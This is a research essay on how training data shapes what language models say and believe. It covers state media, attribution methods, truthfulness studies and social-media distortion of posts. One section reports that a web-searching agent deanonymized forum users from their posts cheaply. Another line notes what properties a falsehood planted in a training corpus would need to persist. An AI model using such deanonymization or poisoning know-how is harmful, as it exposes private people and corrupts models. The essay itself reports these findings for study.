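Nobody appears to have measured how many exposures it takes for a model to pick up an opinion. The best evidence concerns large bodies of one-sided text from governments. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) conclude from six studies that government control of the media already affects model output through training data. Commercial models gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders when asked the same questions in Chinese rather than English. Across countries, models were also more pro-government in tone in the languages of places with less media freedom. The cross-country comparison is a correlation, and models might differ between languages for other reasons, but the project also includes pretraining experiments.

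The opinions in a corpus can affect the opinions in a model's answers. The governments in these studies have two advantages over an individual, such as a blogger who writes in English about cars in town centres: they publish in bulk, and they can keep opposing views from being published. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) argues that Russian law suppresses alternative views on certain topics, so the text that remains tends to show one state-approved view. The model's developers filtered Russian-language web text on those topics for this reason.

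If 37,500 people each wrote as much as the writer above and agreed about something, their combined writing could well affect a model's answers. Each person would still contribute very little to the effect.

### Tracing an answer back to a text

Exposure counts are averages over many texts, so they can't show whether the woman's own post affected a particular answer. She would need a way to attribute the answer to its training data. The direct test would be to retrain the model without her post and compare the two versions, but that costs far too much to do for each document.

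Influence functions are a mathematical shortcut for estimating how the model's predictions would change if developers retrained it without a given example. *Concept Influence* (2026) defines the score a little more broadly, as how much giving an example more or less weight changes a chosen behaviour. If the estimate is right, a high score for her post on a question about her town would mean that the post had pushed the model towards its answer.

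Estimates of a training example's influence may often be inaccurate. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which these estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the examples. *Under the Influence* (2026), which tests influence estimation on pretraining data, finds that the top-ranked examples are relevant on average but do not always have the property in question. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes earlier work in which the most influential passages for a fact did not always state it, though this gap narrowed in larger models. Some developers also find that the calculation takes too much computation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead retrieves training text that resembles the output, which does not establish that the text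 caused it.

A simpler tool, *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), is available for the Olmo models, whose training data is public. It searches trillions of training tokens for word-for-word matches with stretches of a model's output, then ranks the documents that contain them. This works well for quotations but badly for rewording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on program code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 it was much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source first. If a model gives the woman's traffic count in its own words, OLMoTrace will probably miss her post. Even a match would show only that the words were in the corpus, since the model could have learned them elsewhere.

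Both approaches need access to the training data, so nobody outside the companies can use them on ChatGPT or Claude. Most claims that a particular writer influenced a commercial model are based on the model's style or apparent knowledge, and few rule out other sources.

### The case for writing for AI readers

Some people write for models anyway. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who has written about language models since the early days of GPT-3, makes the fullest case for it. He argues in *You Should Write More Online* that people who stop publishing erase their facts, values and preferences from future models. He would pay to have his site in training corpora, and he uploads heavily documented source code so that models will become more useful to him. He also argues that text published now might matter more than later text, because developers increasingly train models on the output of earlier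 ones, which could pass on its influence. He suggests that writers ask of each piece, "is this useful for an LLM to learn?"

Gwern's evidence that one person's writing can change a model is mostly personal. He reports that current models can take on a "Gwern" mentor persona, often when a conversation turns to the nature of language models, and that an observer known as Janus traces this to Gwern's early writing about GPT-3. This evidence is anecdotal, and nobody has tested it by training a model without his essays. His influence is at least plausible here because, by his account, he was one of the only people seriously asking what it is like to be a language model.

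The economist Tyler Cowen is another writer associated with the idea. The blogger Scott Alexander discusses both men's project in Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs* and comes away unconvinced. He asks what would happen if he wrote a good argument for atheism. If a model takes a weighted average of everything in its corpus, his essay disappears among thousands of years of writing on religion. If the model thinks the question through for itself, a superintelligent one would get far beyond anything his essay could add. Writing for AI makes sense only if there is some middle ground where other text does not drown out a good essay and the model's own reasoning does not make it redundant. (He expects post-training to settle such questions anyway, and sets this aside for the sake of the argument.)

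The averaging half of the dilemma is probably right for atheism, because the competing text is enormous and even sevenfold upsampling would change little. It is wrong as a general account of how models learn. A model's prediction depends on context, and in some contexts one writer supplies most of the relevant text, so that writer's share of the whole corpus is a misleading measure of influence. An essay can also have more influence than its length suggests if readers restate its argument, since each restatement exposes the model to it in new words. This depends on human readers, so it favours essays that people would want to read regardless of AI.

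The other half depends on whether reasoning can replace the text. It can perhaps replace an argument, but not facts that follow no pattern, like the birthdays that Kalai and colleagues use as their central case. However intelligent a model is, it cannot work out how many cars crossed a market square on a Tuesday in 2022, or why a shopkeeper who had opposed the plan changed his mind, so someone has to write these things down. Alexander's middle ground therefore exists, but it consists mostly of first-hand reports and includes few essays on old questions.

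First-hand reports still face the problem of exposure. A single account of one morning's traffic is the sort of thing a model is least likely to retain from training. Search avoids this problem because an assistant that finds the page needs to read it only once. Alexander mentions that GPT sometimes answers his questions by referring him to his own posts, and he would consider it good work if it did the same for the next thousand people. A model with search can do that even if it learned little about the writer in training.

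### What public writing reveals about its author

Publishing more also makes a person easier to identify. Gwern concedes this, warning of "truesight", a model's ability to infer things about writers from their text, and of software that recognises authors by style. He says models can already identify his anonymous comments.

Training alone seems to give models a fairly weak ability to link ordinary people's usernames to their personalities. Wei and colleagues added chats to the *Hubble* corpus under random usernames, and each chat reflected an invented personality. When given a username and ten descriptions, a model picked the right description little better than chance. When given a description and ten usernames, the best accuracy was 34%, on chats that had appeared 64 times.

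Models that can search the web are much better at identifying people from their writing. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each user's posts, and the researchers removed names, handles and other direct identifiers. They then gave the summary to an agent, a model that plans and runs its own web searches, and asked it who the person was. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 users (67%). It sometimes declined to answer, but when it gave a name, it was right about 90% of the time. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

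Lermen and colleagues point out that these users were easier targets than most, because people who link to their LinkedIn profile are not trying to hide. A separate system, which searched a fixed set of candidates, matched 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles while keeping 99% of the matches correct. It matched only 2.8% when linking the same people's accounts across different film communities on Reddit. The researchers also tried the agent on interviews that Anthropic had published with details redacted. They judged that it had identified 9 of 33 scientists, though they could not fully verify the matches.

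An agent can identify a writer from public posts even if no model has trained on them. Opt-outs and objection forms keep text out of a training corpus, but they don't stop an agent from reading a public page, and a single post can contain the clue that identifies its author. Following Gwern's advice to write under a stable pseudonym increases this risk, because the name that lets a model connect a writer's ideas also lets an investigator find all of the writer's posts in one place.

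## How a model chooses between true and false statements

Web text contains both right and wrong answers to the same question, so how often a statement appears in a model's training data does not determine whether the model will repeat it. For example, TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, includes a question about cracking your knuckles, and GPT-3 answered that doing it a lot may give you arthritis.

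### Misconceptions then and now

Lin and colleagues tested four families of models in 2021. The best was the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, which answered 58% of the questions truthfully when given a prompt that encouraged truthfulness. A person with internet access answered 94% truthfully. Within a family, though, the largest model was generally the least truthful. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied only "You smash a mirror," while the largest replied that you will have seven years of bad luck.

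Small models did well partly because they said so little. But larger models did better than small ones on questions with the same wording pattern and no misconception behind them, which suggests that the larger models had learned the superstitions along with everything else in their training text. GPT-3 would probably score higher than 58% on misconceptions in general, because Lin and colleagues had dropped many questions that it reliably got right.

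Most of these were base models, so the result is weak evidence about current assistants. Newer evidence is limited and conflicting. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) compares people with models on 28 statements about autism. The models were wrong 44.8% of the time and the people 36.2%. GPT-4 had the lowest error rate of the models, at 41.6%, but it dates from 2023. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) reports that models did better than people on popular psychology myths, such as the idea that handwriting reveals personality. That paper took its myths from a book that debunks fifty of them, so the web may contain more refutations of these than of myths about autism, though this is only a guess. Together, the two results make it unlikely that models are simply better or worse than people at rejecting myths.

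### Inferring what kind of author is writing

A model that always repeated the most common statement would repeat popular myths. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) argue that models can do better by inferring from the context what kind of author is writing and predicting what that author would say. They define a persona as a group of sources with shared features. For example, the BBC and the New York Times write in a similar formal style and agree on many facts, while a conspiracy site differs from them in both respects. Once a model has learned to recognise the reliable group, it can also be accurate on subjects where it has seen little text from any one member.

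The first evidence comes from Alpaca, a small assistant model from 2023. Researchers gave it TruthfulQA questions and recorded the numbers inside the model as it processed each question, before it began to answer. A simple classifier trained on those numbers predicted whether the answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (a common measure of a classifier's accuracy) of about 65%. This is better than guessing but far from reliable. The cue had to be in the question, perhaps in its style or a false assumption built into it.

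The stronger evidence comes from fine-tuning, a short round of further training on examples of the desired behaviour. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest. An automated judge rated 39% of its answers truthful before this training and 74% after it. Fine-tuning on false answers instead lowered this to 10%. The test questions were about other subjects, so the model could not have learned their answers from the examples. Training on 20% of the questions worked about as well as training on 80%, as one would expect if the training selected a persona that the model already had. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia did not help, so it is unlikely that the model improved merely by getting used to answering questions.

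Some of the gain may come from the model learning to contradict people. Joshi and colleagues point out that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, training on true answers raised truthfulness only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered it to 31%, so the harm carried over much more clearly than the benefit.

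To connect personas to training data, the researchers built an artificial corpus of arithmetic with invented operators. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one. For example, its true meaning might be addition, so that applying it to 3 and 2 gives 5, and its false meaning subtraction, which gives 1. In one version of the corpus, two of the four sources used the true meanings at least 80% of the time and the other two at most 20%. In another, every source was right about some operators and wrong about others. The researchers trained a small model from scratch on each version and tested whether they could use its internal numbers to predict if its next answer would be true. The predictions worked much better when the corpus had a group of consistently reliable sources.

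### Why a model would represent truth at all

The next-token training objective has no term for truth, yet researchers have repeatedly found that a simple classifier can separate true from false statements using a model's internal activations. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that does not depend on writing style. True statements tend to appear near each other, as do false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false will therefore predict the second one better.

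They tested this on texts that each made two unrelated statements, such as one about the capital of France and one about Churchill's nationality. In a proportion $\rho$ of the texts both statements were right, and in the rest both were random. A model that knows the facts and works out which kind of text it is reading will have a lower penalty on the second statement. When there are many possible answers, the saving comes to

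$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits, where one bit is the information in a coin toss. The saving is largest, at one bit, when half of the texts are true. When 99% are true it is only about 0.08 bits, but this was still enough. A one-layer model memorised the facts within its first 1,000 batches of training text. After about 7,500 batches it also began to separate true texts from false ones internally, and it became less confident of the right answer to the second statement whenever the first was wrong.

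The separation still appeared when 99.9% of the texts were true. When all of them were true, it appeared only in a simplified version of the model with fixed attention. Recognising false statements doesn't help a model predict texts that contain none, so training on a corpus with no errors might produce a model that has learned the facts but can't detect when a text gets them wrong.

Real models show some of the same behaviour. Ravfogel and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 on sentences about which language a person speaks. The correct answer was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. When they shifted the model's internal numbers in the direction that separates true from false sentences, the correct answer became more probable again, so the model still had the right answer available after reading the false sentences.

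The evidence that falsehoods cluster in natural text is weaker. It comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators labelled every event. Two events from the same article both had the label "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But this style of annotation records whether a text presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not happen could get the same label as a lie.

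The definition of "truth" in this work is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes that models will reject popular myths. In the artificial corpus, the true answer is the one that training texts give most often for a subject. If most writers blame arthritis on knuckle-cracking, this mechanism would class the myth as true and the correction as false.

### A corpus that contradicts itself

In real text, true and false statements differ in style, frequency and the text that surrounds them. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) removed these differences to test whether training itself favours correct answers. The corpus contained 5,000 generated mathematical problems, each included twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. Both solutions had the same format, so only the mathematics showed which was wrong.

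He used two kinds of error, random and consistent. In one of his examples, the problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, and the correct answer is 2x + 15. In the random version, a step contains an arbitrary slip, so the answer might be 2x + 11. In the consistent version, every problem of a given type uses the same false rule. If the rule is to multiply only the first term in the brackets, for instance, the answer is 2x + 5.

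The main measure is the share of probability that a trained model gives to the correct solution, out of the total for that solution and every wrong one that the error generator could have produced:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

Half of the solutions in the corpus are correct, so a model that merely reproduces the training frequencies scores 0.5, meaning no preference.

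Earlier work mostly used a pairwise test, which compares the correct answer with a single wrong one and so exaggerates the model's preference for correct answers. Suppose a problem has 12 possible errors, the average in this corpus, and the model cannot predict which one will appear. A model that only matches frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 among the errors, or about 0.042 each. The correct answer is then 12 times as likely as any single error, so the model gets a perfect pairwise score without preferring correct answers. Comparing the correct answer with all 12 errors combined gives it a share of 0.5.

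Krestnikov found the following on models trained from scratch, with no post-training:

| Parameters | Pairwise accuracy, random errors | Share, random errors | Share, one consistent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the model gave the correct answer 59.0% of the probability against random errors. This preference is real but modest, at 9 points above neutral, whereas pairwise accuracy suggests 37. A second corpus with a different generator gave 59.4%. The smaller models' low shares don't mean that they preferred errors, because small models also scatter probability over answers they have never seen. On a related test, the smallest model gave the correct answer only a 64.1% share even after training on a corpus with no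 errors.

Models of every size showed no preference for correct solutions over wrong ones that followed one consistent false rule. The correct solutions' shares fall slightly below 50% because the wrong solutions were a little shorter, and models give shorter texts more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the correct one's share was 49.3% for the 86-million-parameter model. Larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, gave similar results on a similar corpus, where the correct solutions' share was 54.5 to 56.8% against random errors and 49.3 to 50.7% against a consistent false rule.

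### The compression explanation

The paper's title refers to an explanation that failed when tested. A model predicts text well if it finds short descriptions of it. Correct solutions all follow from one set of rules, whereas a model has to memorise random errors one by one, so it might favour correct solutions because they take less space to store. If so, the more complicated a false rule is, the more probability the model should give to the truth instead.

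Krestnikov tested the role of compression with a rule that added a number from a fixed table to a product. The correct share should have risen as he lengthened the table, but at 86 million parameters it was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% for tables of 1, 4, 16 and 64 numbers. In another test, he drew each error at random from a set of false rules. Going from one rule to two raised pairwise accuracy from 47% to 79%, but the correct share stayed at about 48%. An earlier version of the paper had treated the rise in pairwise accuracy as its main evidence. He now keeps compression as a motivation for the experiments and no longer claims it as their result.

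The 55.6% for the shortest table is also an exception to the main finding, because a table with one number is a single consistent rule, yet the model still favored the correct answer. That rule made only the first multiplication wrong and left the other steps correct. Krestnikov has not tested an explanation for the difference, so it is unclear which kinds of consistent error a model resists.

Predictability seems to matter more than complexity. In a further experiment, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which error the corpus contained, a pattern that a model could learn. The correct share fell to between 43.1 and 44.7% in models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. The models may just have become less certain in their arithmetic, rather than adopted the false system. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still received 65.1% of the combined probability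 of that answer and the particular error used in the corpus.

Frequency matters a great deal when the error is consistent. When the training data had 60 wrong solutions for every 40 correct ones, a 3.5-million-parameter model favoured the wrong answer in 72% of pairs, and this rose to 90% with 80 wrong solutions for every 20 correct ones. The pairwise test is fair here because each problem has only one possible wrong answer. Random errors had much less effect, even when they outnumbered correct solutions. With four random errors for each correct solution, an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct answer 36.1% of the probability, compared with the 20% that frequency alone would predict.

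The models are small and the main corpora are mathematical, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial systems. He also tested 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs in which he replaced names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an even mix of original and altered paragraphs chose the original in 46 to 49% of pairs, so they did not filter out a consistent falsehood in ordinary prose either. The corresponding test with random names has too many possible errors to add up, and he draws no conclusion from it.

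### True or merely plausible

The knuckle myth is common, but it also sounds right, and a model could score well on many tests of truth by tracking what sounds right. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate truth from plausibility in Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion). They began each prompt with obvious claims already labelled true or false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The model then had to judge either one of 287 surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, or one of 277 plausible misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles.

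The test covered many checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining. The models switched back and forth between favoring plausibility and favoring truth, even after trillions of tokens. The same thing happened on other tests in which a shallow pattern competed with the right answer. The most striking swing was in arithmetic, where the larger Olmo 3 model scored 81% at 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% at 2.19 trillion and 81.7% at 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable throughout.

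Wen and colleagues ruled out a few simple causes. A single training step barely changed the behaviour, and averaging five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. Their preferred explanation is that general and shallow methods compete for limited capacity, and the most recent training data determines which wins. This is close to Gu and colleagues' knapsack account of rare facts. In a small arithmetic experiment, they chose data to favour one kind of method and the swings settled down as intended, but they have not shown that this works for choosing between true and false statements.

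These swings complicate any comparison of corpora. If one model trains on a carefully selected corpus and another on ordinary web text, and a researcher tests each only once, the difference in truthfulness may depend partly on where each model was in its swings. Testing several checkpoints or training runs would give a more reliable answer. Wen and colleagues ran the truth test only on pretraining checkpoints, so their results don't show how much of the switching remains in a finished assistant.

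### Whether models rely on better sources

If models infer how reliable an author is, they should also give more weight to an encyclopedia than to fan fiction when both are in the prompt. Assistants that search the web need to do this all the time. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) checked whether models do this, using documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, so that the models could not answer from memory. GPT-4o wrote the documents in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to unsigned conspiratorial rants, and each had a matching web address. Every prompt included an instruction to disregard untrustworthy sources.

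The test has three tasks. In the first, only an untrustworthy source contains the answer, and the model should say that it doesn't know. In the second, a trustworthy source and an untrustworthy one give different figures, and the model should report the trustworthy one's. In the third, the model writes a summary and should leave out anything that appears only in the untrustworthy source. The error rates below are for tests that used fan fiction as the untrustworthy source and, where there was a trustworthy one, Britannica.

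| Model | Should decline to answer | Should choose the better source | Should leave the bad source out of a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

The models were fairly good at choosing between two sources, especially those that reason at length before answering. They were very bad at ignoring a poor source when it was the only one. Yet all of them could identify the better sources when asked directly. In one case, Gemini's reasoning included the statement that fan fiction is not a factual source, but its summary still included a grant programme that existed only in the fan fiction. Reddit misled the models more than the other poor sources did. When the prompt contained both Britannica and Reddit, o3 used material from Reddit in 60.8% of its summaries. This is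 arguably the most forgivable error in the test, since plenty of what people write on Reddit is true.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. The documents were artificial, and models sometimes treated their subjects as possibly invented. Error rates were somewhat higher on pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, at 28.8% for GPT-4o and 24.0% for Gemini. The articles in these pairs were more similar in style, which probably made the choice harder.

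Ahdritz and Kleiman suspect that the weakness starts in pretraining, where models aren't told who published a document and have to judge its reliability from style. They suggest that labelling training documents by source could help. Their results also limit the persona hypothesis, because a model may represent an author's reliability and still fail to use it when the only answer it is given comes from an unreliable author.

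### Scattered mistakes and shared myths

Suppose a hundred web pages report how many cars cross the woman's market square in an hour. Thirty give her figure of 900, and the other seventy give seventy different wrong figures. A model that matches these frequencies assigns a probability of 30% to 900 and about 1% to each wrong figure, so its most probable answer is right even though most pages are wrong. Now suppose a newspaper misprints the figure as 9,000 and the seventy wrong pages all copy it. The proportion of false pages is the same, but the model's most probable answer is now 9,000.

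Krestnikov's experiments suggest that scattered mistakes harm a model's accuracy less than shared ones do. When his 86-million-parameter models wrote out their most probable solutions, those trained with random errors got 52.8% right, compared with 35.5% for those trained with errors that followed a consistent rule. Scattered mistakes still do some harm, because assistants often pick their words partly at random instead of always taking the most probable one. A model that gives the right answer a probability of only 30% would then usually give a wrong one, even if it ranks the right answer first. Removing such mistakes from a corpus should raise the probability of right answers that the model already ranks first.

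A shared myth needs a different remedy, because next-token training does nothing to counter it. Adding accurate text can help by changing the proportion of true to false statements, as it did in the knuckle corpus. Context can help with less effort if the people who repeat the myth write differently from those who correct it. A model can then learn to associate each answer with a kind of author, and post-training can steer it towards the reliable kind, as fine-tuning did for Alpaca on TruthfulQA. Krestnikov's models had no such cue, because his right and wrong solutions looked exactly alike.

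The hardest myths to correct are therefore probably those that careful writers repeat, such as an error copied from one textbook to the next. These myths appear often and consistently, among true statements and in a trustworthy style. Anyone planting a coordinated falsehood in a training corpus would want it to have the same properties.

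## How commercial platforms change what people say

How often a corpus repeats a claim affects whether a model repeats it. On social media, the number of posts behind a claim may have little to do with how many people believe it. That is the core of a common objection to training on public posts, which has three steps:

1. Commercial platforms earn money from attention, so they reward some statements and suppress others.
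2. Public posts are therefore a poor record of what people believe.
3. A model that trains on those posts learns the distortion.

Only training experiments can settle the third step. The first two are about people and platforms, and social scientists have tested parts of both.

Most platforms sell advertising, so they want people to keep scrolling. A ranking program predicts how likely a user is to respond to each post and puts the posts most likely to get a response at the top. Milli, Carroll and colleagues report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) that in April 2023 Twitter's program predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Such ranking can promote anger without anyone intending it, but the psychologist Molly Crockett calls the amplification of outrage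 "a clear consequence of social media's business model" in the British Psychological Society's *“Liking” outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future*.

"Poor record" in the second step could mean that people write things they don't believe, or that everyone is sincere but some views get written down far more often than others.

### A small minority writes most of the posts

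In a 2024 review of research on online norms, the psychologists Claire Robertson, Kareena del Rosario and Jay Van Bavel argue that norms on social media are often more extreme than norms offline, and that people who read a lot of social media come to misjudge what others think, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Small fraction of hyperactive social media users generates vast majority of toxic online content*. Their main evidence, as described in Slashdot's *Are a Few People Ruining the Internet For the Rest of Us?*, is that 10% of users produce roughly 97% of political tweets and 0.1% of users share 80% of fake news. The University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure, attributing over 90% of political content online to 10% of users.

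If 10% of users write 97% of the tweets, they write on average 291 times as much per person as the other users. If they write 90%, the ratio is 81, so most users still contribute very little to the record.

That alone doesn't make the record misleading. Let $p$ be the share of people who hold a view, and $r$ the amount that each of them writes on average, divided by the amount that each of the others writes. The view's share of the text is then

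$$s = \frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)}$$

Suppose that 40% of people in the town from earlier want to close its centre to cars, and that on average they write four times as much about it as everybody else. Their view then makes up 73% of the posts. This distortion comes from a link between how much people write and what they think. If both sides write the same amount on average ($r = 1$), the posts match the town's opinion exactly, even if ten people on each side do nearly all the writing.

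There is evidence for such a link. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment led by William Brady, who says that a small number of extreme users account for a disproportionate share of toxic posts. But $r$ will vary by subject, and nobody can work it out from the posts themselves.

A small minority also writes nearly all books and newspaper articles, but newspaper editors decide how much space each writer gets. On a platform, the people with the most time and the strongest feelings can post as much as they like.

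### Likes teach people what to post

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues asked whether rewards change what people write. They labelled 26,000 tweets by hand for moral outrage and trained a classifier on them. A tweet counted as outrage if the writer reacted to a perceived moral wrong with feelings such as anger or disgust, and blamed somebody or wanted punishment. They then collected the tweet histories of people who had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court hearings in 2018, and of a less political group who had tweeted about a passenger's forcible removal from a United Airlines plane. Together, the two groups had 7,331 users and 12.7 million tweets.

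When likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets doubled, the user expressed 2 to 3% more outrage on the next day they tweeted. This estimate controls for how often people tweeted, how many followers they had and how much feedback their other tweets received. The effect is small, but Brady and colleagues point out that it could add up over time and across a network, and that politicians can see feedback rise by far more than 100%. The effect was also weaker in people with a longer history on Twitter. The researchers suggest that these users had already adjusted. If so, the estimate understates the total change, but the data don't show how those users wrote before they joined.

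Outraged posts tend to earn more likes. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* cites earlier work in which each word with both moral and emotional content raised a tweet's expected retweets by about 20%. Milli and colleagues note that attempts to replicate such findings have had mixed results.

Tweet histories can't show cause and effect, so Brady and colleagues also ran two experiments with 120 people each on an imitation of Twitter. On each of 30 turns, participants picked one of two ready-made political tweets to post, one outraged and one neutral, and saw how many likes it got. When outrage earned more likes, they chose it more and more often. In the second experiment, some participants got more likes for neutral tweets, and they learned to post those instead. Likes therefore teach people to post whatever the audience rewards, which on political Twitter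 was often outrage.

The participants were told to collect as many likes as possible, and they didn't write the tweets. The experiments therefore show that people learn an audience's taste quickly, but show much less about how often they give up their own opinion to suit it. Brady and colleagues also stress that they measured the expression of outrage and could not measure the feeling. If expressed and felt outrage differ online, an angry post is weak evidence that the person who wrote it is angry.

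### Ranking changes feeds more clearly than it changes posts

Milli and colleagues tested whether engagement ranking favours divisive posts after allowing for which accounts people choose to follow. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that saved the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

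The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the tweets vary). For political tweets alone, the difference was 0.75. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Participants said they wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18, but they liked its choices overall slightly more, by 0.06.

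Other work also finds a gap between engagement and what people say they want. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants ordered feeds by values they had chosen, and the order was uncorrelated with that of their engagement feeds. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults clearly distinguished posts that draw engagement from posts that an ideal feed should put first.

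Arguing may explain part of the gap. *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (404 Media, 2026) covers an audit of 715 American users of X in the autumn of 2024. Posts from the accounts they followed matched their stated values, but the algorithm tended to amplify posts that went against those values. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions yet seemed to have an outsized effect on the feed, so people who argued with posts they hated got more of them. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that the company had since changed the program and, by his own figure, cut such posts by an order of magnitude. If he is right, people posting in different years had rather different incentives.

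All of these audits measure what people see, whereas a training corpus contains what people posted. An angry tweet that the algorithm showed to a million people still counts as one tweet in the corpus. Ranking therefore distorts a corpus only if it changes what people write, or if developers select posts by popularity, as Dolma's developers did when they required a minimum score for Reddit comments.

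The best test of whether ranking changes what people write is an experiment described by Northwestern University. Researchers randomly assigned 2,000 American users of Bluesky, an open social network, to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. Compared with a chronological feed, an engagement-ranked feed showed people about 37% more moral outrage and political content before the election and nearly 80% more afterwards, but it did not significantly change what they posted, liked or shared.

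By contrast, *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four studies with 7,295 participants in a simulated environment, where engagement ranking made moral and emotional political posts look more normal than they were. That impression partly explained why participants intended to post more of the same. Intentions in a simulation are weaker evidence than eight weeks of behaviour on a real network, so the Bluesky result should count for more, though it can't rule out slower change. Milli and colleagues suggest that years of ranking may already have altered what people write. If so, even chronological feeds contain posts shaped by ranking, and comparisons with them will underestimate its effect.

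Some of the reward for bad information comes from readers, and would remain if nobody sold advertising. Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, compared how users responded to news links on seven platforms, including LinkedIn, X and Mastodon. A non-profit organisation develops Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order. As Dolan (2025) reports in *New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower-quality news*, lower-quality news drew more engagement across platforms, while the political slant that did well depended on each platform's dominant politics.

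A feed can also change what people believe, which the objection overlooks. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. The algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted posts by traditional media. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, perhaps because people kept following accounts they had found through it. If these users then posted about Ukraine, their posts could accurately record what they now believed, even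 if someone objected to how they came to believe it.

### What people hold back, and what they say for an audience

Posts that people decide not to write leave no trace. In the invented town, supporters of the closure filled 73% of the posts because they wrote four times as much. Their share would be the same if they wrote at an ordinary rate and opponents withheld three out of four posts for fear of a row with their neighbours. A researcher could not tell the two cases apart by reading the posts. To measure self-censorship, a researcher has to ask people what they left out, or compare what the same people say in public and in private.

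Brady and colleagues' first experiment comes close to showing how people fit their speech to an audience, though none of the studies above counted withheld posts. Before posting, participants scrolled through 12 tweets from their supposed new network and tried to learn what its members liked. For half of the participants, 75% of those tweets were outraged; for the other half, all were neutral. On the first turn, before any likes had arrived, the probability of choosing the outraged tweet was roughly 83% in the first group and 37% in the second. Participants were assigned at random, so the two groups should have held much the same beliefs, yet a reader of their posts would have thought them very different. Participants were instructed to please the network, which probably exaggerated the gap.

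On the real Twitter, people with more ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage, even after the researchers controlled for each person's own ideology. The networks may not have caused the outrage, since people who like expressing outrage may seek out extreme networks.

People also misjudge their audience. In the Bluesky experiment, users of the engagement feed underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. Though the experiment did not test this, people who think everybody else is comfortable with abuse may well stay out of the argument, which would leave more of it to abusive users.

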